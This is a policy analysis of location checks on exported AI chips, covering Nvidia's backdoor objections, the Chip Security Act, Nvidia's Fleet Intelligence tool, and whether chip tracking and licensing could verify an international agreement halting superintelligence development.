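Nvidia made its security argument in an August 2025 blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Nvidia argued that putting a backdoor (a hidden way into a device) in every chip would help hackers, because anyone who found it could attack all the chips at once. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip encrypted users' messages but had a built-in way for the authorities to read them. Security experts warned that criminals could exploit the same feature, and the government abandoned the project.

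Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, warns that a location-tracking system would itself become a target, and that its records could reveal where sensitive computing sites are.

The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a timing check has little in common with the Clipper Chip because it can't read what a chip is computing, slow the chip down or switch it off. The center adds that the check would use the same attestation features that Nvidia already promotes to customers who want to keep their data private. It also quotes Nvidia's own post: "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

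This answers the concern about kill switches well, but it is weaker on ordinary bugs. The center says a software update would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, but firmware can have its own. Firmware that answers messages from outside the data centre gives attackers more code to probe, and a flaw in it would probably exist in every chip of the same model. Independent testing before release would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

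The center also overstates the privacy protections. It says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Companies could run the checks that way, but Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and user.

Nvidia's phrase "controlled by the user" is a problem for both sides because the user may be the smuggler. A location check that the owner can turn off meets Nvidia's own standard for harmless software, but a smuggler will turn it off. Removing that option will catch more smugglers, but Nvidia can then no longer cite user control to rebut the charge that the check is a backdoor. The best compromise is probably to let owners turn the check off but require them to explain why their chips have stopped reporting their location. Inspectors and suppliers would then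 put pressure on the owner, and nobody outside the data centre would control the chip.

### Would foreign buyers turn to Chinese chips?

A foreign government that believes American chips send information to Washington may prefer a slower chip that doesn't, regardless of how the timing check works. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, says that tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". According to Transformer, a tracking mandate could undermine the United States' goal of having the world build its AI on American hardware, because it could drive customers to Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier.

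The industry's best evidence came on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, the slower chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published its blog post within a week.

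Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, and no American law required a location check in the H20, but the proposal alone had given a foreign regulator grounds for suspicion, or at least a pretext. This supports the industry's claim that customers may not distinguish a location check from a backdoor.

The summons is much weaker evidence about buyers in other countries. The controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China, which also has its own chip industry to protect. That gives it a reason to discourage purchases from Nvidia that a cloud company in Malaysia doesn't have. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips within a year.

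Nvidia's interests also differ from those of Congress here. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang defended selling older generations of chips abroad, including to China, if the government allows it. The May 2025 bills would have required location checks on exports to every foreign country, including the H200s that BIS now considers licensing for China. Chinese distrust could therefore cost Nvidia lawful sales. Senators who want China to have no advanced American chips have little reason to object to losing those sales.

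The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks could increase exports, because officials who can't detect diversion will restrict sales to whole regions instead. BIS did something close to this in November 2026, when it began requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. A Malaysian buyer can now choose American chips that require a licence, with or without a location check, or chips from somewhere else. The check could make American chips more attractive if it made licences faster or easier to get. However, the Act does not guarantee faster or easier licensing in return for the check, so the buyer might face both the licence requirement and the check.

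Buyers also need a good enough alternative. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were "still far better than anything that China can produce domestically". That advantage lets Nvidia impose conditions now, but it could shrink, which makes the loss of trust a more serious risk over ten years than over two.

The new Fleet Intelligence requirement will provide better evidence than the summons does of whether location checks drive customers away. If foreign cloud companies accept the tool and keep ordering, it will be hard to argue that the checks do. If many refuse it, the industry will have its first example to support that argument.

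### Is the technology unproven?

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and common standards before Congress legislated. According to the Center for AI Safety, the groups also said the technology should first be "validated at a global deployment scale."

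The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed chip-tracking mandates in March 2026. It called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

It is fair to call location checks on AI chips "new", though neither timing signals nor signing replies is new. Calling the checks "untested" was mostly fair too, despite the H100 prototype.

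The association's phrase "potentially infeasible" was already hard to defend when it sent its letter. Nvidia had said that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety, and had announced its own monitoring tool three months before the letter. The association could still argue that a method that works on one chip might fail too often on a million, but that is a reason to run a trial. The March text of the bill also gave Commerce a year to write its rules and allowed audits as an alternative.

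The center accuses the trade associations of creating a Catch-22 by opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as a reason for delay. The criticism is fair if companies also refuse to run trials. Only the chipmakers can meet the demand for validation on a global scale before any requirement takes effect, because nobody else can sign the firmware.

The objection to the deadline was stronger. Critics of the original 180-day deadline noted that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters replied that the necessary key is already inside Nvidia's chips, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that deployment could take as little as six months. Even on that optimistic estimate, the original deadline left no time to test the firmware or fix problems.

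Nvidia could now settle much of this argument by running a trial on its customers' chips and publishing the results, which would help Commerce more than another year of letters from either side. It says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. If even 1 per cent of chips at their declared locations failed a timing check each month, a trial on that many would produce about 1,000 failures a month, enough to learn whether firewalls, slow networks or faulty hardware were to blame.

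### Would honest customers bear the burden?

Hoefer calls location verification mandates "regulatory theater". He argues that legitimate companies would pay for tracking systems, deal with unclear rules and explain false alarms, while experienced smugglers would keep using shell companies and complicated financing.

The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill allows audits or company statements where timing checks would not work. These options burden companies unevenly, though. In Malaysia, a large American cloud company could rely on paperwork, while a local competitor might have to install software, open its firewall and admit inspectors.

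The direct cost looks modest. Even the most expensive landmark network, shared among 100,000 chips, would cost about 0.4 per cent of each chip's price a year. The staff time customers would spend on failed checks is harder to estimate and could matter more to a small company.

Hoefer would prefer better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud companies. These measures would help, but they burden honest customers too, and paperwork did not stop Nvidia from certifying Megaspeed as a cloud provider. They also can't show whether a chip has moved since the sale, so officials have good reason to use location checks as well.

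A chipmaker earns the same money whether a chip ends up in Malaysia or China, and tighter checks could reveal that a good customer was a smuggler. The center quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The evidence for this accusation about motive is mostly circumstantial, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of Huang's Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Still, the incentive is a good reason not to let chipmakers alone decide how thoroughly to check for smuggling.

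### How Nvidia's position changed

Nvidia at first denied there was a problem. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Transformer. In December 2025, the company announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install. It told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling.

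Huang's earlier remarks about smuggling drew scrutiny from two senators in March 2026, after prosecutors charged three men tied to the server builder Super Micro. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether the remarks had influenced officials' decisions to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China.

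By June, Huang was making a different argument, telling shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips were unworkable, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (Stan, 2026). Chinese buyers evidently found them workable, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that diverted chips supplied about a third of the AI computing power in China.

But six other companies signed a letter that month backing the Chip Security Act. The weight of their support depends on what each company sells. A mandate would bring new customers to a company that sells location checks or chip security, so its support is weaker evidence than support from a chipmaker, which would have to implement the mandate and might lose sales.

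Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the House bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the bill's anti-smuggling measures. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this," but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

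Foster's account is plausible because it fits what Nvidia had already said about feasibility and what the company did later that month. But Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only account of the conversation. It is also unclear what the representatives thought they could do. The latest drafts accept audits and company statements as well as timing checks, so they may have meant only that a company can carry out an audit, which would be a minor admission. If they meant timing checks on every exported chip, they privately contradicted their own trade association.

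Foster did not ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. That would go well beyond checking where the chips are.

Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks after Foster's interview and one day before Huang's first appearance in Congress. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that called the wider package a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The timing suggests that political pressure had more to do with the shift than any technical breakthrough, since Nvidia had introduced the tool almost a year earlier.

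### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for managing large numbers of chips. A customer installs software on its servers, and the software sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to a central dashboard. There the customer can see the condition of its chips at each site and spot failing parts.

The software can estimate a chip's location by timing messages to Nvidia's servers, and the chips already have keys that identify them. Nvidia has not published the time limits it uses, the accuracy of the estimates, or the share of chips that fail the check even though their location was reported correctly.

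Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". A BIS auditor could therefore ask a cloud company for the tool's records instead of relying on a spreadsheet of serial numbers. How much more reliable those records are depends on whether the chip signs each reply and who times it. If the auditor sees only a report that the customer's computer produced, the customer may be able to alter it.

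A clean report also covers only the chips the customer has enrolled. Suppose a company in Johor receives 1,000 chips, enrols 700 and sends the other 300 to Shenzhen. Its dashboard would show 700 healthy chips in Malaysia and no alarms. To notice the missing 300, an auditor would have to compare the dashboard with a list of every chip the company had received.

Nvidia may not have a list of the chips each cloud company has received, because other firms build and sell the servers. It could ask all of those firms to report the serial numbers they deliver to each cloud company, and refuse to activate support for any server it could not trace. Without a step like this, Fleet Intelligence can confirm where known chips are but can't show that none are missing.

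The tool also cannot show who is renting a chip. To address this, Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote access rules worldwide, and it supports legislation to give those rules a stronger legal basis.

### What Huang told the Senate

On 3 December 2026, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence to the Senate Banking Committee as a tool to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a year after Nvidia had declined to say whether the product could do that.

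In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. He also told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the tool. This repeats the trust objection, but his company has decided to require the tool anyway.

When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said the difficulty was knowing who the end users were, "because obviously they're not my customers." CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China. Both statements may be sincere, since Nvidia's direct customers are mostly large firms and Huang said he believed the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after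 computer makers had built the chips into their systems. But that makes confidence in direct customers a poor guide to where the chips end up.

Senator Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public by saying there was no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, according to Mollman, adding that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. With a location record, the exchange would have depended less on what Huang believed, because senators could have asked which chips had failed their checks, when Nvidia found out and whether it kept selling.

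Huang's testimony contains a good commercial argument for a mandate, although he did not present it as one. A customer who dislikes location checks can threaten to buy from AMD or another American rival if only Nvidia requires them. A law that applied to every American supplier would remove most of that leverage, and Nvidia could blame Congress for the inconvenience. The customer could still buy from a Chinese supplier, so a law would not completely solve the trust problem.

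### Nvidia's rule compared with a law

The table compares Nvidia's requirement with Huizenga's June 2026 amendment. The final text in the defence bill may differ.

| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Foreign cloud companies that specialise in renting out Nvidia chips | Exporters of covered data-centre chips, whoever designed them |
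| Method | Fleet Intelligence, alongside Nvidia's site visits | Audits, company statements, timing checks or another method, as Commerce decides |
| Who sets the standard | Nvidia | Commerce |
| Penalty for breaking the rule | None named | Fines and prison terms under export-control law |
| Who can weaken or end it | Nvidia | Congress, or Commerce through a waiver |

Nvidia's rule targets a sensible group, since Megaspeed was one of these foreign cloud companies. But C4ADS has traced other chips through university purchases and transshipment in South-East Asia, which a rule for cloud companies would miss. The rule also would not cover chips from AMD or other designers. The Act could cover all of these cases.

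The voluntary rule may have an advantage with chips already in use abroad, most of which the May 2025 bills would not have covered. Nvidia could tell a cloud company to enrol all its existing chips or lose access to new ones. The announcement does not make clear whether Nvidia will do this.

Nvidia has also strengthened its internal oversight. A new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and the board, and the board has set up a committee to oversee export controls. They may do the job well, but they work for the company whose sales would suffer if they found a problem. BIS audits provide some outside scrutiny, but the customer supplies the records and the agency has few staff to check them.

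A law might not fix this, because Commerce could rely heavily on company statements and the Act does not require the independent operator that CSET recommends. But the Act would let officials set a common standard and demand information from everyone in the supply chain, including resellers that Nvidia can't compel to answer questions because it has no contract with them.

The difference in penalties is even larger. Nvidia can stop selling to a customer, as it did with Megaspeed, but Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Under the Act, the government could fine or prosecute anyone in the supply chain who broke the rules. Losing supply is still a strong threat to a cloud company that wants the next generation of chips, and Nvidia can cut off a customer faster than prosecutors can bring a case.

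Fleet Intelligence could also create legal risks for Nvidia. A failed check would be a red flag under existing export law, so a company that wanted to avoid such warnings would have a reason to keep the tool's coverage narrow or its alarm threshold high. The Commerce Department could remove that incentive by setting both itself, even if Nvidia continued to run the software.

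## Could location checks limit chip supply to members of a halt agreement?

Location checks could help a group of countries keep AI chips among themselves, but the checks alone could not enforce a halt to superintelligence development. They could reveal that a registered chip had left a member country or stopped responding, but they could not find chips that a non-member had made for itself or show what any chip was computing.

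Export officials mostly worry about resellers and smuggling rings. Members of a halt agreement would also have to worry about one another's governments.

### What the proposals ask for

No such agreement exists, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for training the most powerful AI models. The agreement would start with a unique identity for every chip and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, and later add security features inside the chips.

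Belfield's agreement would let members keep training powerful models under supervision, so it would not be a halt. A halt agreement could also offer access to chips in return for accepting rules, though the rules would be much stricter. This bargain is plausible because few companies make the essential parts. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

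*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until they can manage its dangers. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Members could generally sell AI chips to one another, but by default they would refuse to sell to anyone else. If China joined, the United States would by default have to approve sales to Chinese buyers that it now restricts.

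The draft asks a great deal about where chips are:

- Members must keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that they have declared to the treaty's technical body.
- Within 120 days, they must submit a register of those chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They must update it at least every 90 days.
- They must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
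- A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.
- The technical body coordinates the tracking of new chips from the factory until someone installs them at a declared site.

Limiting chip supply to members would depend mostly on inspectors and paperwork. The draft would require location-tracking firmware on any chip that receives performance or security updates, but it describes this measure as "not robust against determined nation-state adversaries" and notes that owners could refuse the updates. It rates the firmware as somewhat useful for finding clusters of about 16 to 100 chips and gives it no role in finding larger ones, which satellites, sales records and inspectors can detect more reliably.

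### What a halt would demand of a location check

Export officials mostly need to know that a chip is not in China. Members of a halt agreement would need to know that it was in a particular declared building, because the host country might be misusing it. In the best test so far on a server with a Blackwell chip, timing placed it within 44 km of its data centre. A member could move chips from a declared site to a secret one 20 km away and still pass a test of that accuracy.

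A landmark inside the declared building could narrow the location estimate to a kilometre or two. But the other members would need someone they trust to guard it, and that person could also count the chips.

A government has advantages that a smuggling ring lacks. It can pay for a laboratory to extract chips' keys, and it controls the customs officers and the police. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's police accompanied the American inspectors, but under a halt agreement the police might work for the government suspected of violating it.

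A small number of diverted chips also matters more under a halt agreement than under export controls. Another 1,000 smuggled chips would add about 0.2 per cent to the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers diverted in two years. Under a halt agreement, someone could use 1,000 chips to break the central rule in less than a fortnight. The times below come from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. The last column is based on their estimates of how easily governments could find each cluster.

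| H100s in one cluster | Time to reach the training limit | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

A training run could exceed the draft's limit and still fall far short of producing a superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computation as the draft allows. The draft sets a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous, and because better training methods keep reducing the amount needed. It cites an estimate that the computation required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. The draft therefore bans much AI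 research as well as large training runs, since a location check that could miss a few hundred chips would become useless if training methods kept improving.

Small stocks are also hard to find by random sampling. If members held ten million chips and 1,000 were missing, officials would have to check about 30,000 at random for a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

Members would also have to agree on who ran the landmark servers. A dishonest operator could clear a cheating country or accuse an honest one, so neither the United States nor China would want the other to run the servers alone. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would do its own checking. For timing checks, the two governments could likewise run separate landmarks and compare the results.

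Members would still have to decide whether to trust the chips. Beijing might suspect that American agencies had copies of the keys in Nvidia's chips, and Washington might suspect the same of Chinese agencies and Huawei's chips. If a chip's designer could have helped someone forge its reply, even a perfectly timed reply would be weak evidence of the chip's location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with relying on security features inside chips.

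### A member that secretly re-exports chips

Suppose a member has 50,000 registered H100s and secretly sends 2,000 to a non-member. If landmarks challenged every chip daily, those 2,000 would stop responding or respond from too far away, and the operator would know within a day or so. Without the landmarks, the other members might wait up to 90 days for the next register, while the missing chips could reach the training limit in six days. Timing checks would mainly add early warning to MIRI's draft.

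The member would then have to explain why the chips had stopped responding. It could not say that they had broken and been scrapped, because it would have no destruction certificates. Inspectors who asked to see 100 chips at random would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

A well-prepared government could hide the loss with extracted keys and replica servers, so inspectors would have to test the machines as well as count them.

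The draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member may search vehicles leaving the site. But the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other could treat the refusal as evidence of guilt, but inspectors still could not enter the site.

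Even a successful check would show only that the chips had gone. To learn who had them, members would need informants or intelligence agencies.

### A member that leaves

A country that withdraws openly from the agreement has no need to deceive the other members. Its chips would respond from their declared sites until its government disconnected them. The other members would know how many chips the country had and where they had last been, but could not control them.

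Scher and colleagues' draft would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the country would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions.

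The draft would let members sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware as a last resort to stop a country from developing superintelligence. Up-to-date records of where chips are would make such an attack easier to plan, which might deter countries from leaving the agreement but also from joining it.

Members could reduce the danger in advance. The draft would let the executive council cap the world's annual chip production so that nobody could build up a large surplus. It also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, which makes sense because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a departing country for much longer. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Location checks would help by confirming that the chips were still abroad.

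### A non-member with its own chips

Location checks would miss chips that a non-member designed and made itself, as well as older American chips without the necessary firmware. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, which also makes its own AI chips. China could use all of these chips without oversight if it stayed out of the agreement. If it joined, it would have to declare them, and the other members would have to search for any it left out.

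That search would be easier for larger clusters. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, so the site needs large power lines that satellites can see. A cluster of 1,000 draws 0.7 megawatts, which would probably not stand out at an ordinary industrial site. To find a cluster that small, governments would rely more on sales records, informants and monitoring smugglers.

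Checks on members' chips would still help indirectly. If members could account for nearly all of their own chips, a non-member could expand only by using old stock, making its own chips or renting time on machines elsewhere. The draft would allow such renting under supervision, though members could ban it. The scheme would be much stronger if China joined, because few other countries could build a large stock of chips without buying from members.

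### Why location does not show use

A chip can stay in its declared building, respond to every challenge on time and still be used to train a forbidden model. An agreement would therefore also need a way to check what the chips were being used for.

MIRI's draft would first concentrate the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but inspectors would have continuous access. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell whether a group of chips was being used for something forbidden, the operator would have to switch them off.

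Compute accounting is one way to detect hidden jobs. The operator declares every job the chips have run. To check the declarations, verifiers rerun random parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. They also estimate the chips' total work, for example from power use, and compare it with the declared total. A large gap would suggest a hidden job.

The estimates would have to be very accurate. 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, a training run that reaches the limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent of the total. Verifiers whose estimate was off by 5 per cent could miss such a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors, which a halt agreement could not.

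Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Chips training a large model together must constantly share results, while answering users' questions requires much less communication between groups of chips. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The chips could then serve existing models but could not easily join a large training run.

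This approach is attractive because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and does not expose anyone's code. But it would not be enough to enforce MIRI's limit, because under the draft's assumptions, 128 H100s working alone would reach that limit in about three months. Inspectors would need smaller groups or another check on what each group was doing.

Belfield mentions a simpler test, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is running. The test resembles a location check, and a chip could fail either one for the same innocent reasons, such as a bad connection.

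All these methods mainly address training, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. This undermines Scher and colleagues' August 2025 judgement that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Inspectors would probably have to monitor some of the work that existing models do, which is harder than spotting a new training run.

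### Chips that stop without a licence

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would build the check into the equipment. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, a tamper-resistant processor sits beside each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The guarantee would be flexible because members could change the rules it applied without replacing the hardware.

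Chips could also be designed to run only while they hold a valid licence, signed with a key that their owner does not have. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. A country that left a halt agreement could keep its chips, but they would stop working when their licences ran out. Unlike location checks, this would solve the problem of withdrawal, provided that the country could not bypass the licence check.

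With 30-day licences, a country that left the agreement just after a renewal could use 10,000 H100s to do about 25 times the permitted amount of training before the chips stopped working. To keep that cluster under the limit, its licences would have to expire after about 28 hours. But with licences that short, a failure in the renewal system could soon shut down chips, including those used by hospitals and banks.

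Members would also have to decide who could refuse a renewal. If Washington alone signed the licences, it could switch off every other member's data centres. The draft suggests requiring approval from several countries, but if all of them had to approve, any one could shut down the rest. If a majority were enough, a country that distrusted the majority would be unlikely to join. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a milder version, in which a country licenses its own chips while other countries watch. That would expose a hidden cluster if its operators requested licences, but it would not stop a country that had decided to leave.

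The idea also conflicts with the kill-switch clause in Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act. Under the clause, Commerce could not cite the Act as an instruction to require chips that stop working without a renewed licence, though the clause does not forbid such chips. Because the amendment also drops workload verification from the studies Commerce must conduct, the Act might lead to little research on the two additions a halt agreement would need most.

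If the United States joined a treaty, Congress could pass a separate law to carry it out, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. By then, many more chips without the licensing feature would be in use. The political problem may be harder than the legal one, because foreign buyers can read the clause as assurance that the Act is not a plan to switch off their chips. Under a licensing treaty, they would have to accept that their chips could be switched off.

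### How long would it take?

Inspectors could start quickly, but secure chips would take years. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the verification methods they survey need years of research before they can be used, although physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. The estimate for on-chip mechanisms in MIRI's draft comes from a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues.

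| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips and installing cameras | Available now, if governments grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Informants, interviews and intelligence work | Relatively little preparation | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
| One version of the flexible guarantee | Under two years to design and test, followed by fitting to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart |
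| On-chip mechanisms that resist a state afraid of being caught | Two to five years to develop | Scher and colleagues |
| Getting those mechanisms into use | One to two more years to refit chips already under tracking, or perhaps four to introduce new chips | Scher and colleagues |

The last two rows add up to three to seven years with refitted chips, or six to nine with new ones. Less secure versions might be ready within months. The estimate for refitted chips assumes that officials already know where the chips are, which is a good reason to start a registry early.

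MIRI's draft is less consistent about how long finding existing clusters would take. The treaty text gives members 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 H100s. The estimates in an appendix are ten days for clusters of more than 1,000, 100 days for those of more than 100, and two years for the smallest. The appendix seems more realistic, so members would probably miss the 120-day deadline.

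*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no overall date. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure properties such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

According to the paper, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The layers that depend on people are cheaper and could start sooner. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 paper named 287 contributors, any of whom might have reported a violation. But automation reduces how many people need to know about a secret project, and the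 leading laboratories have already automated much of their programming.

The six layers are also meant for an easier task than the one MIRI's draft would require. They are meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a scheme that did this well could still miss a cluster of 100 chips.

### Would export checks help or hinder a treaty?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a narrow setting for testing methods that a later agreement could use. They add that smuggling makes a future agreement harder to verify, because governments cannot easily track or recover diverted chips. If location checks keep chips in their registered data centres, inspectors would have fewer to search for later.

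Rehman would require the record of chip locations and users that the Chip Security Act makes optional, partly because it could help verify a treaty. MIRI also lists chip tracking and research on location verification among the steps governments could take now.

A few years of export checks would give a treaty organisation facts it would need, such as how often compliant chips fail a check, how long they go without responding and whether owners report resales. The results would be much less informative about governments, because catching a reseller in Johor doesn't show that a check would catch a government with its own chip laboratory. The checks would also test only where chips are, not how they are used.

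The opposing argument is that a treaty would need China's cooperation, while the Chip Security Act treats China as a place where chips must not go. The Chinese government has already cited American tracking proposals as grounds for suspecting that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors. If the United States spent five years using location checks to keep chips out of China, Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that the same system had become a neutral tool for both sides.

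Stronger mechanisms would deepen that distrust. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could spare third countries from wider export controls, because officials could find and deactivate chips smuggled into restricted countries. That would suit a Malaysian buyer, but it would confirm to a Chinese official that Washington wanted the power to disable foreign computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that chips with built-in enforcement could serve hostile purposes, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any action.

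The same paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although both could have used the information to choose targets. That exchange was mutual, whereas under the Chip Security Act Washington would learn where foreign data centres keep their American chips, but nobody would learn where the chips in American data centres are.

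The trial is probably still worth running, because smuggling would also damage any future agreement. Commerce could limit distrust by having an independent operator run the servers, letting foreign experts examine the firmware, and publishing the false alarm rate. It could also invite other governments to run the same checks on a few data centres in the United States. That would cost little and give China some evidence that the checks could apply to both countries.
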